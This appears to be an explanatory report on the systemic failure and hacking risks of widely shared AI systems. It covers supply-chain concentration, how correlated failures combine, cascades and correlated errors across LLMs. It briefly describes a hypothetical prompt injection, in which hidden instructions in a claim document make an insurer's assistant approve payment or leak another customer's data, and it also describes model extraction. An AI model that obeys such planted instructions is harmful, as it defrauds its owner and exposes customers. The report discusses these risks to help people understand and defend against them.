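# Systemic failure and hacking risks of widely deployed AI systems

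## What are the two risks, and how concentrated is the supply of AI?

In this report, an artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that learns from data to fill in missing information, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a scan shows a tumour, or which word comes next in a sentence. Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use such systems, and many of them buy the systems instead of building their own. When many buyers choose the same few products, two risks grow. One is systemic failure, in which a single fault affects many organisations at once because they all depend on the same product. The other is hacking, because an attacker who learns to fool or take over one product can try the same method on everyone who uses it.

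The word "systemic" comes from finance, where it refers to the breakdown of a whole system rather than one of its parts. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, apply the idea to AI and distinguish the failure of one widely adopted model from the failure of several models together. They also object to how the European Union's AI Act identifies dangerous models. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations). A modest system deeply integrated into critical infrastructure could escape that test, while an enormous model with few users would not. The objection seems right for this report's purposes, because the number of organisations one fault can affect depends more on how widely a model is used than on its size.

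A model is the part of an AI system that makes predictions. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) gives the usual definition, a function that takes a list of features (such as income and past defaults) and returns a category or a number. Examples in the White House's *An Economic Framework for Understanding Artificial Intelligence* (2024) range from text autocorrect to algorithms that set prices, drive cars and write essays. A large language model (LLM) is a model that developers train on very large amounts of text and that produces text, code or actions in response to input. An LLM also makes predictions, and Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection* (2022) describes recent advances in AI generally as improvements in prediction. An agent is an LLM connected to tools, so that it can read files, send messages or run programs. An API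 is the interface through which one company's software sends requests to another company's model. A customer who uses an API never holds a copy of the model, so the provider can change or withdraw it. An attacker with an account can query the model just as a customer does.

### The risks in *Prediction Machines*

The same three economists wrote *Prediction Machines* (2018), a business book about what happens when prediction becomes cheap. Its eighteenth chapter names six risks for organisations. A reader's outline, *prediction machines book summary*, lists them as predictions that discriminate, confident but wrong predictions where data are thin, false input data, too little diversity among systems, interrogation by outsiders, and manipulated feedback that teaches a system destructive behaviour. Low diversity, false input and interrogation matter most here because each gets worse as more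 organisations share a system.

The economists compare diversity among AI systems to biodiversity. A choice that lowers the risk for one organisation can raise the risk of massive failure for the group. If every farmer in a valley plants the highest-yielding variety of wheat, each does well until a disease arrives that this variety cannot resist. Banks that all pick the most accurate credit model face a similar risk. Each bank makes fewer mistakes than before, but every bank now makes them on the same applicants, and a serious flaw in the model affects all the banks.

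False input is data that someone has made to mislead the system. In 2018 the obvious examples were doctored images and forged records. Ordinary text can mislead an LLM, because the model reads its instructions and its material through the same channel and can mistake one for the other. Educated Guesswork's *ai security policy* (2026), a working draft, states that a system's behaviour becomes untrustworthy whenever it takes input from any third party, and that current best practice is to assume the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. This standard is demanding because email assistants, CV screeners and customer-service agents constantly read third-party text.

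Interrogation means sending a model many inputs and studying the answers. An attacker may use those answers to build a copy of the model, either to steal it or to find its weaknesses. A diagram in cleverhans' *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (2020) shows why the two aims call for different copies. The original model draws a line between two groups of points and puts a few of them on the wrong side. A thief wants a good product, so he would prefer a copy that classifies those points correctly. An attacker looking for weaknesses wants a copy that makes the same mistakes, because he means to exploit them in the original. If fifty firms use the original, the same attack may work on all fifty. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, warns in *Hacking AI* that developers often cannot patch weaknesses in machine learning as they would patch ordinary software. The weakness may lie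 in what the model learned rather than in a faulty line of code.

The list predates the spread of LLMs but still holds up well. It omits the most obvious failure, which is that the system stops working.

### Three ways to fail

A hypothetical insurer with a few hundred staff has bought an AI assistant that reads incoming claims, checks them against the policy and proposes a payment.

The assistant can stop working. Claims pile up, screens show error messages, and someone calls the vendor within minutes. The outage may be very expensive, but it is obvious.

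It can also give wrong answers. Suppose it misreads one clause in a class of flood policies and proposes to refuse valid claims. The refusals have the same format and tone as the correct decisions, and the dashboard still shows the service working normally.

An attacker can also take over the assistant. For example, a claimant might submit a document with hidden instructions that make the assistant approve the payment or pass on another customer's details. The assistant still handles every other claim normally, and the attacker has good reason to keep it that way.

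Wrong answers and takeovers are harder to notice than a stoppage because neither interrupts the service. Someone has to compare the output with the correct answer, which is often expensive to obtain, available only later or never known. A lender, for example, never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, says in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that the quality of LLM output can be harder to assess than that of a numerical forecast, partly because LLMs can be wrong while appearing confident. World Commerce Review's *AI and systemic risk* lists the difficulty of detecting errors first among the dangers of these tools.

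An error shared by many firms can look like an unremarkable local decision to each of them, so detecting it requires seeing enough cases. "Managing AI Risk", a chapter in *Prediction Machines* (O'Reilly), begins with Latanya Sweeney, a former chief technology officer of the US Federal Trade Commission. A colleague searched for her name online and found advertisements suggesting that she had been arrested, which she never had been. Sweeney had to test names systematically before she could connect such advertisements with black-sounding names. A single employer also sees too little. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) points out that a study of one employer cannot show whether rejection at one firm predicts rejection at another.

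After a takeover, the system acts under permissions that its owner granted, so the logs may show an authorised program doing the sort of thing it is authorised to do. Official statistics are of limited help. Many financial authorities collect reports of cyber incidents, including AI cases, but the Financial Stability Board notes that the AI cases can be hard to identify.

### What lies beneath one product

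The insurer signed one contract, with the assistant's vendor, but it depends on many other companies. The Financial Stability Board divides the supply chain of generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or code) into five layers: hardware, computing infrastructure, training data, foundation models and user-facing applications. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others build on, and LLMs are the main kind. From the insurer's side, it helps to split infrastructure into data centres and cloud services, and to add the insurer at the end of the chain.

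The supply chain starts with chips. Firms such as Nvidia and AMD design them, and TSMC is one of the few companies that can manufacture the most advanced ones. Data centres house the chips and supply them with power and cooling. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out the computing capacity. A model developer uses that capacity to train an LLM on data it has gathered or bought, and then to run it for customers. The vendor sends each of the insurer's claims to the LLM through an API, adds instructions and a screen for staff to use, and sells the result as a claims assistant, which the insurer deploys. The insurer has no contract with the chip maker, the data-centre operator, the cloud company or the model developer, and it may not know who they are.

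Faults travel up this chain at different speeds. A shortage of chips limits new capacity but does not affect running systems for months. A power failure at a data centre can stop the assistant in seconds. A new version of the LLM may change the assistant's answers overnight, even though neither the vendor nor the insurer has changed anything.

Supervisors call such distant suppliers "nth parties", and the Financial Stability Board says they are among the hardest things to assess. Some financial firms buy chips directly, but many more depend on chip makers through their cloud service. Even a firm that gets a component directly from its source may do so without a contract. Pre-trained models often come without a formal one, and users of open-source software libraries have little recourse when a serious bug turns up.

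Counting companies can also mislead, because the same company may operate at several layers of the supply chain. Large technology firms now offer chips, cloud capacity and models together, tuned to work best with one another and at prices that discourage mixing suppliers. This is convenient for customers and often cheaper, but it also means that a buyer's separate suppliers may all depend on the same company a layer or two down.

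### How concentrated each layer is

The published figures vary in quality. The best come from British finance, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have surveyed firms about their use of AI. The table includes them and the only good figure for a vendor's reach among large American employers.

| Layer | What the evidence gives | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The most concentrated layer; no percentage | October 2025 | Financial Stability Board |
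| Data centres and cloud | Top three cloud providers have about three-quarters of cloud use in UK finance; no separate figure for data centres | 2024 | Financial Stability Board |
| Training data | Much of it proprietary or bought from aggregators; no percentage | October 2025 | Financial Stability Board |
| Foundation models and other AI models | Top three providers make up 44% of those that UK financial firms named, up from 18% in 2022 | 2024 | Financial Stability Board |
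| Vendors' products | Varies by use; over 60% of the Fortune 100 use HireVue's hiring algorithms | May 2023 | Bommasani and colleagues |
| Deploying organisations | Third parties implemented 33% of AI uses in UK finance, up from 17% in 2022 | 2024 | Financial Stability Board |

The figures for model providers, which rose from 18% to 44%, appear to count how often firms named a provider, not how much money or work went to it. The earlier survey came out in October 2022, just before ChatGPT, so part of the rise probably reflects the arrival of a new kind of product with few makers, rather than firms leaving many older suppliers for three. In 2024 the supply of models was still less concentrated than cloud, but it was becoming more concentrated.

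However, the British firms rated only about 16% of the AI uses that third parties had implemented, and 12% of those built on foundation models, as highly material to their business. Foundation models made up 17% of all their AI uses. Judging by these figures, a failure at a leading model developer in 2024 would have inconvenienced most of the firms but caused a crisis at few of them. But the firms rated their own uses, and their answers are now two years old. They also ranked dependence on critical third parties second among AI risks to the financial system, behind cybersecurity.

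Small organisations may have less choice than large ones. The Financial Stability Board cites surveys by the Swiss financial supervisor, which found that many smaller institutions rely on outside providers for all their AI applications, and that over 90% of respondents using AI in 2024 used chatbots from AI firms.

Hiring is the clearest case outside finance. Bommasani and colleagues report that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. They also report that in May 2023 the users of HireVue, which sells such software, included eight of the ten largest US federal agencies and most of the Fortune 100 (the hundred largest American companies by revenue). Both figures come from earlier sources. The 90% figure covers only hiring software, not American firms' use of AI in general. HireVue's client list gives an upper bound on the reach of any one of its models, because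 a vendor may build a different model for each client. The list alone is therefore not enough to establish what Bommasani and colleagues call algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms.

Open-weight models reduce this concentration somewhat. Their developers publish the learned numbers inside the model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. On 1 July 2025, six of the 25 top-ranked LLMs on LMArena, a public leaderboard, had open-source licences, although the Financial Stability Board judged that proprietary models remained more widely used. An organisation with its own copy can keep working when the developer's service goes down, but its copy makes the same mistakes as every other copy. Attackers can also download the model.

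Several of the most useful figures do not exist. The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. The authorities defined AI so differently (a few had no definition) that adoption rates are hard to compare across countries. Their own surveys mostly cover financial firms and generally leave out AI providers, who know more about which firms use which services. There was little sign that anyone had looked closely at how quickly a firm could replace one AI service with another, and without that information, market share is a poor guide to how long a failure would last. The number of financial firms using each common pre-trained model would come closest to measuring how far one fault could spread, but so far it is only on the Board's list of indicators that authorities might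 collect.

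## How does sharing one system turn scattered failures into one large failure?

Suppose a supervisor did have that number, and it showed that 100 firms were using the same pre-trained model. To judge the danger, she would have to compare them with 100 firms that each run their own model. The figures in the following comparison are invented for illustration.

### One hundred firms

Each firm's AI system has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. The failure can be an outage or a day of wrong answers, and the arithmetic is the same for both.

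If the firms have separate systems that fail independently, the expected number of failures is 100 × 0.01 = 1 a day. No firm fails on about 37% of days, exactly one fails on another 37%, and three or more fail on about 8%. The chance that ten particular firms fail while the other 90 keep working is 0.01^10 × 0.99^90, and there are about 17 trillion ways to pick ten firms out of a hundred. Multiplying the two and adding the much smaller chances of eleven or more failures gives the chance of ten or more failures on one day, which is about 1 in 13 million, or roughly once every 36,000 years.

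If all 100 firms instead use one system that also fails on 1% of days, the expected number of failures per day is still 1, because a 1% chance of 100 failures averages out to one. But all 100 firms now fail together on three or four days a year, and none fail on the other days. No firm could tell from its own record whether the firms share a system, since it fails on 1% of days either way.

### What a small correlation does

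Most real arrangements lie between these extremes. Firms with different vendors may still share a cloud service or foundation model. The correlation r measures how much two systems tend to fail on the same days, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together).

The usual measure of spread is the variance, which is the average squared distance between the actual number of failures and the expected number. For a single firm with failure probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), or 0.0099 here. For N firms, one adds up N of these terms and then adds r × p(1 − p) for every ordered pair of firms, of which there are N(N − 1). The total is

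variance of the number of failures = N p(1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) r]

With 100 firms, the variance is 0.99 when the correlation r is 0 and 99 when r is 1. When r is only 0.1, the variance is already about 10.8, roughly eleven times its value when r is 0. This small correlation has a large effect because the variance is the sum of 100 terms for individual firms and 9,900 terms for pairs of firms.

If each firm's 1% daily chance of failure consists of about 0.9 percentage points from its own faults and 0.1 from a component that all the firms share, the correlation between their failures is nearly 0.1. Nine in ten of each firm's failures are its own, so its engineers could reasonably treat the shared component as a minor concern. Yet that component brings down all 100 firms on one day in 1,000, or about once every three years. Smaller, more frequent clusters of failures could produce the same correlation,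 so the correlation alone does not determine how bad the worst day is.

Correlation also limits what an organisation gains by combining many systems, for example by averaging their forecasts. Dividing the formula by N² gives the variance of an average of N equally correlated errors, where σ² is the variance of one system's error:

variance of the average = (1 − r)σ²/N + rσ²

The first term shrinks towards zero as N grows, but the second does not depend on N, so the variance can never fall below r times that of a single system. If r is 0.1, ten systems reduce the variance to 19% of the single-system figure, and 100 systems reduce it to 10.9%. Adding another 900 would reduce it by less than one more percentage point. The variance with 100 such systems is about the same as with nine independent ones.

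*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) derives the same floor for LLMs that trade in a market, and puts it at roughly half the single-model variance for the seven models tested.

Sharing one system also weakens backup checks. The insurer from the previous section might add a second agent to review the claims assistant's decisions. If each agent gets 1% of claims wrong and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 claim in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.1, both are wrong on about 1 in 900, and with a correlation of 1, the second agent catches none of the first agent's errors. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on one base model can fail on the same inputs at the same time. Choosing the same model for both agents creates this risk even before they exchange any messages.

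### When one large failure is worse than many small ones

The variance measures how bunched the failures are, and bunching is not always harmful. If 100 firms use an AI tool to draft marketing copy and each loses a day's drafts when the tool fails, the total loss is the same whether the failures happen all at once or over several months. Bunching may even make repairs easier, because one team can fix a shared fault for everyone, while separate faults have to be diagnosed one by one.

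A joint failure does more damage than separate failures would when harm grows faster than the number of firms affected. This happens when the firms need the same people or resources to recover. An insurer whose AI assistant stops working can hire temporary claims handlers, call the vendor's support desk and draw on its reserves. If 100 insurers lose their assistants on the same morning, they compete for the same handlers and wait in the same support queue. A lender willing to support one of them may not have enough money for them all.

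*Systemic consequences of outsourcing to the cloud*, a VoxEU column on banks and cloud providers, argues that outsourcing increases stability in the short and medium term but makes catastrophes more likely. In a crisis every client wants help at once, and according to the column, the provider will probably help defence, government operations and physical infrastructure before banks. Banks also lose in-house experts who could have improvised, because those experts have little to do in normal times once the system is outsourced. Much of this would also apply to an insurer that has let its experienced claims handlers go.

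The column argues, however, that even the loss of a payment system would not usually cause a financial crisis by itself, because critical systems have standby facilities and authorities can provide cash or temporary leniency. The greater concern, it argues, is a major technical failure when markets are already under severe stress. A joint failure can therefore be much worse than scattered ones and still fall well short of a collapse.

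### A more reliable system that everybody shares

So far the shared system has been no more reliable than the separate ones. In practice a specialist provider often has better engineers and more money to spend on reliability, which is a large part of why firms choose it. Suppose the shared system fails on only 0.5% of days.

| | Separate systems, 1% each | One shared system, 1% | One shared system, 0.5% |
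|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a day | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Variance | 0.99 | 99 | about 50 |
| Chance of ten or more failures | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
| Average failures on the worst 1% of days | 4.4 | 100 | 50 |

The better shared system halves the average loss, and every firm is right to prefer it for its own purposes. But it also makes extreme outcomes far more likely than separate systems did.

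Which arrangement is better depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If harm is proportional to that number, the shared system causes half as much harm on average as the separate systems. If harm grows with the square of the number, so that ten failures do a hundred times the damage of one, the shared system causes about 25 times as much. To cause no more harm than the separate systems in that case, it would have to fail on only about 0.02% of days, one-fiftieth as often as each of them.

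A firm or regulator can miss the fat tail by using the wrong measure. Value at risk at the 99% level is the loss that is exceeded on no more than 1% of days. It is four failures for the separate systems and zero for the better shared system, because the shared system works on 99.5% of days. A system that can bring down all 100 firms therefore looks safe by this measure. Expected shortfall, which averages the losses over the worst 1% of days, is 4.4 failures for the separate systems and 50 for the shared one, as the table's last row shows.

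Nagaraj and Lee (2026) find the same problem in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, which simulates AI agents that take financial actions. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. With no safeguards, an agent's value at risk is about $17,000 and its expected shortfall is about $166,000. The paper then calculates how much capital each agent would need to cover its recoverable losses at the 99% level. A single agent needs $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, the figure falls to $153 each, compared with an expected loss of $59. If the 256 agents share one base model, it falls only to $782. The parameters are illustrative, so the fivefold gap between the two fleets is not an estimate for any real bank, but it shows how a reserve large enough for independent agents could be far too small for agents that share a model.

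*Cloud outsourcing and financial stability risks* (Asensio, Bouveret and Harris, 2021), a paper from the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, uses some real data to model 20 members of a clearing house. A clearing house stands between buyers and sellers and collects collateral from both. It can manage without one or two members, but it may be unable to operate if several cannot post collateral at the same time.

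When the members run their own systems, each has a 0.18% chance per hour of a new outage and a 78% chance per hour of fixing one. With cloud providers the figures are 0.056% and 24%. Cloud outages are therefore about a third as common but last about three times as long, and a member spends roughly 0.23% of its time in outage either way. Yet a joint outage of at least two hours, large enough to disrupt the clearing house, becomes around a thousand times likelier. (The article puts the threshold at three firms in its text and four in its table, but one provider's outage is enough to reach either.)

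The thousandfold increase is probably an overestimate. The model assumes that firms running their own systems fail independently, but the same cyberattack or software bug can hit many of them. Asensio and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption overstates the effect of the cloud. Their data were also limited. They used outages at ten clearing houses to estimate outages at the members, and one company's figures to represent all cloud providers.

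A more robust lesson is that faster repair helps more than fewer faults when only an outage of eight hours counts as systemic. In one version of the model, doubling the cloud's hourly chance of repair brought the risk down to the target, while halving the frequency of outages did not. A claims assistant that fails briefly every week might therefore be less dangerous to an industry than one that fails every other year and stays down for days.

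When a shared system makes predictions, sharing it may not even reduce average losses. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of a group's decisions, even if it is more accurate for any one member using it alone. This can happen without an outage or unexpected shock, for example when employers or lenders screen applicants.

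### Common causes and cascades

In every example so far, one fault has hit all the firms directly, which engineers call a common cause. The firms need no contact with one another, and each would have failed even if the others had kept working. In a cascade, by contrast, one failure overloads or damages the next system, which then does the same to another. A cascade can therefore reach a firm whose system has no fault and shares no component with the first. Older accounts of systemic risk in finance focused mainly on cascades. Hacker and colleagues cite a definition from the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz, in which one event sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets.

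Failures in computer services often cascade through retries. A program that gets no answer in time usually sends its request again. This works well for a brief glitch, but if the service is slow because it is overloaded, every retry adds to the load.

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds for an answer and retry up to three times. For 200 seconds the load jumps to 20 requests a second. When it returns to normal, the server again has slightly more capacity than it needs, but the queue does not drain. Once about 100 requests are waiting, a new one takes around ten seconds to reach the front, and by then its client has given up and tried again. With three retries each, 9.5 original requests a second can become as many as 38.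 Ten minutes after the spike ends, the queue is still full and the server is doing almost no useful work.

A failure that outlasts its trigger in this way is called metastable, and someone has to break the loop to end it. In the simulation, limiting new requests to 8 a second let the server recover quickly. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) describes a standard classification in which the trigger may either add load or remove capacity, so losing part of a data centre could start the same loop as a rush of customers.

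Retries often help to prolong large failures. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a study of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses, in which retries helped to sustain more than half. A separate study of over 3,000 cloud issues, cited in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026), found that roughly a third of failures spread from one component to another. These figures concern cloud software in general, but programs that call an LLM through an API may also retry. Software engineers have long made clients wait longer after each failed attempt, and randomised the wait so that clients do not all retry at once. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* argues that such rules govern one client at a time, while the damage comes from the whole network of services calling one another.

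Users who switch providers after a failure can also set off a cascade. Suppose four AI providers can each serve 100 units of demand and each is serving 80. If one fails and its customers spread evenly over the other three, each of those faces about 107 units and is overloaded. If a second provider then fails, the remaining two face 160 each. If every provider had started at 70 units, the three survivors would have had about 93 each and coped. Four providers can absorb the loss of one if each is using no more than 75% of its capacity, and with two providers the limit is 50%.

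The two kinds of failure call for different defences. Nagaraj and Lee find that dividing a fleet of agents into separate segments can limit contagion between them but does not lower the minimum risk created by their shared model. Using a different provider as a backup reduces the shared exposure, but it creates a path for a cascade because customers' emergency plans all send traffic to the surviving providers at the same moment. A firm that tests its backup when traffic is low can confirm that the connection works, but not that the backup has enough capacity for other customers switching at the same time.

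## Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

A backup provider with enough spare capacity protects a firm against an outage, but it protects against wrong answers only if its model is right where the first provider's model is wrong. Training the two models separately doesn't guarantee this. Long before LLMs, engineers assumed that separately written programs would fail on different inputs, and in the 1980s two computer scientists tested that assumption.

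### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and a vote decides the output. As with the insurer's second agent, how much this helps depends on how independently the versions fail.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million inputs and checked the results against those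 of a 28th program that had already undergone several million tests.

Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, compared with about 127 if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, compared with less than one expected under independence. On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

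About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. Programs from both universities shared these faults, so local teaching does not explain them. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the program had to use. Knight and Leveson blamed the faults they described on gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, not on the specification. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) studied the faults further and concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would do little to prevent correlated failures.

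Supporters of N-version programming disputed the result, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, complained that some critics had misdescribed their work. They acknowledged that the programs were short, that most of the students had little professional experience, and that the result might not extend to other software. They claimed only that the gain from using several versions could be smaller than it would be if the versions failed independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure* (2026) reports that failures in LLM-written programs were not independent either, and that mixing different models helped only partially.

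### Why separate systems fail on the same cases

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given a reason to expect this. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all programmers who might do the job whose program would fail on x. If a firm picks two programmers independently, the chance that both of their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

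chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the rate at which both systems would fail together if their failures were independent. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Two systems can therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if their makers never met and the systems share no code.

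Suppose two AI assistants from different vendors process insurance claims, and each gets 1% of the easy claims and 41% of the hard ones wrong. If 10% of claims are hard, each assistant's average error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%. If their errors were independent across all claims, both would be wrong on 0.25% of them. If their errors are independent only within the easy and hard groups, both are wrong on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41², or about 1.7%, nearly seven times as many. When the first assistant is wrong, the second is wrong 34% of the time. The correlation r between their errors is 0.30, which puts a firm limit on what an insurer can gain by adding more assistants of the same kind.

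The same example shows how systems' errors can become more correlated as the systems improve. If both vendors eliminate every error on easy claims, the average error rate falls to 4.1%, but the chance that both are wrong barely changes. A larger share of the remaining errors is therefore common to both, and r rises to 0.38. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off in ordinary programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse.

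### Commercial services before the spread of LLMs

By the early 2020s, several competing firms sold image recognition, speech recognition and text analysis through APIs. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, looked at these services together instead of scoring each one separately. They found that some people were misclassified by every model and could not have avoided the error by switching providers. Improving individual models mostly did not change this pattern.

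Difficulty explained some of the shared failures. In medical images of skin, the models tended to fail together on cases that dermatologists also got wrong. But Toups and colleagues found that human error and ambiguity accounted for only part of the shared outcomes. The models may also have shared training data, components or methods. These services predate most of today's LLMs, so the study is better evidence that competing commercial products can fail together than of how large the problem is now.

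### What more than 350 language models got wrong

The largest comparison of LLMs is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025). They took models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by the AI company Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong.

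| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions per model | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same answer when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Pairs of models above that baseline | 100% | 97.5% |
| Added agreement, same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added agreement, same base architecture | 7.6 points | no data |
| Added agreement, both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

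The baseline is one-third on Helm because each question has three wrong options. Most Hugging Face questions have ten options, so random agreement would be rarer there. The last three rows come from a regression that separates the effects of company, architecture and accuracy. On Helm, two accurate models from different companies tend to agree on wrong answers more than two average models from the same company do. A firm that picks its main and backup models from the top of a leaderboard may therefore get less variety than it would expect from using different companies.

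Some pairs of models made almost identical mistakes. One model from Google and one from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22% of the test, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the models. A hidden common origin would explain thousands of identical mistakes better than independent development would, but nobody has established one.

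Kim and colleagues also had 20 LLMs rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description. They used the ratings to simulate firms that advertised the same job and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each firm used an LLM drawn at random from the 20, around 20% got none. If all the firms used the same LLM, 75% would get none, because every firm would pick the same people. Using a variety of models therefore shut out far fewer applicants than using one model would, but far more than independent choices would. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

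A second simulation gave each firm one vacancy and let applicants choose between offers. Among the markets that used LLMs, firms were least reliable at hiring the best applicants when they all used the same model, which fits Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory. They did best when each used the latest model from one of five companies. Those models were more correlated than a random selection, but they were also more accurate. Applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better when all firms used one model, because the same people received several offers and could choose. Correlated errors are harmful, but a firm that picks a less accurate model just to avoid them may lose more than it gains.

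The 60% figure is how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. It does not measure how often both were wrong. That rate is what matters for a decision with only two outcomes, such as paying or refusing a claim, because two wrong answers are then always the same. Even two models with nothing in common may choose the same wrong answer if a question has one plausible wrong option and two implausible ones.

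### Seventeen questions that every model failed

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how often all available models get the same question wrong. A system that sends each question to one of these models, or takes a vote among them, will be wrong at least that often, because it can only return an answer that one of them gave.

Correlations between pairs of models are not enough to work out how often all the models fail together. For example, three models might answer the same four questions. In one case, all three get the first question wrong, and a different model alone gets each of the other questions wrong. In another case, all three get the first question right, and a different pair gets each of the other questions wrong. Every model gets two questions wrong and every pair shares exactly one mistake in both cases, so the pairwise correlations are the same,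 but all three models fail together only in the first case.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the June 2026 version of the paper, all 67 failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all would fail about 2.1%. The excess looked like an industry-wide blind spot. Chen also reported that 18 models all failed the same 5 of 63 programming problems, and that every model tested failed the same 10 of 79 science questions when the multiple-choice options were removed.

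None of these findings held up in an audit, according to a September correction to Chen's web page, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026). Of the 17 mathematics problems that every model had failed, 16 had grading defects, such as a reference answer in a form that no response could match, and the other involved a truncated answer. After the correction, none of the 330 problems defeated every model, and the best model's score rose from 83.6% in June to 98.8%. Most of the ten science questions that every model had failed made no sense without their answer options. At least one model correctly answered each of the 54 science questions that did make sense without them. Better checking also removed the programming failures. In another benchmark, every model still failed one question out of 124, but reviewers judged that question ambiguous.

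After the correction, the 5.2% should no longer be cited as evidence of a shared weakness, but today's models may still share blind spots. With no failures common to all 67 models in 330 problems, the true rate could still be around 1%, and mathematics problems with definite answers may be the kind of task on which at least one model is most likely to succeed. A firm also uses only one or two models at a time, and these can fail together on many cases that a third would get right.

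### How a test can create agreement

Errors in an answer key make models look more alike than they are, because all of them are marked wrong on the same questions. Suppose two models make independent errors on 5% of questions, and the key wrongly fails both on another 3%. Their measured errors then correlate at about 0.36 instead of 0.

Errors in the answer key could also explain part of the link that Kim and colleagues found between accuracy and agreement. If the key is wrong on 5% of questions, those questions make up at most a tenth of the apparent mistakes of a model that scores 50%, but could make up half for a model that scores 90%. When accurate models give the same correct answer to these questions, they are counted as making the same mistake. Coding tests have the same problem as scores rise. OpenAI, which has audited two coding benchmarks for flaws, reports that the pass rate of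 leading models on one of them, SWE-Bench Pro, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Any faulty tasks that reject every correct solution now make up about four times as large a share of the remaining failures.

The multiple-choice format can itself create a pattern in models' errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, compared 24 models and found that the strongest shared pattern, apart from general skill, was a preference for particular answer letters. The preference stayed with the letters when Ali rotated the options, and the pattern depended on one small model.

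Forecasting questions seem to avoid the problem, since events determine the correct answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions that had already been resolved. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models are effectively a single forecaster with some noise.

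The figure does not support that conclusion. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so the same outcome is subtracted from both models' forecasts. Suppose two people wrote down unrelated random probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2, for events that happen half the time. Their errors would correlate at 0.86, which is higher than the models' figure, because both forecasts would be too low whenever an event happened and too high whenever it did not. The paper's link to its data is an empty placeholder, so readers cannot easily run a better test. A narrower result is more useful. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts would not have removed the bias.

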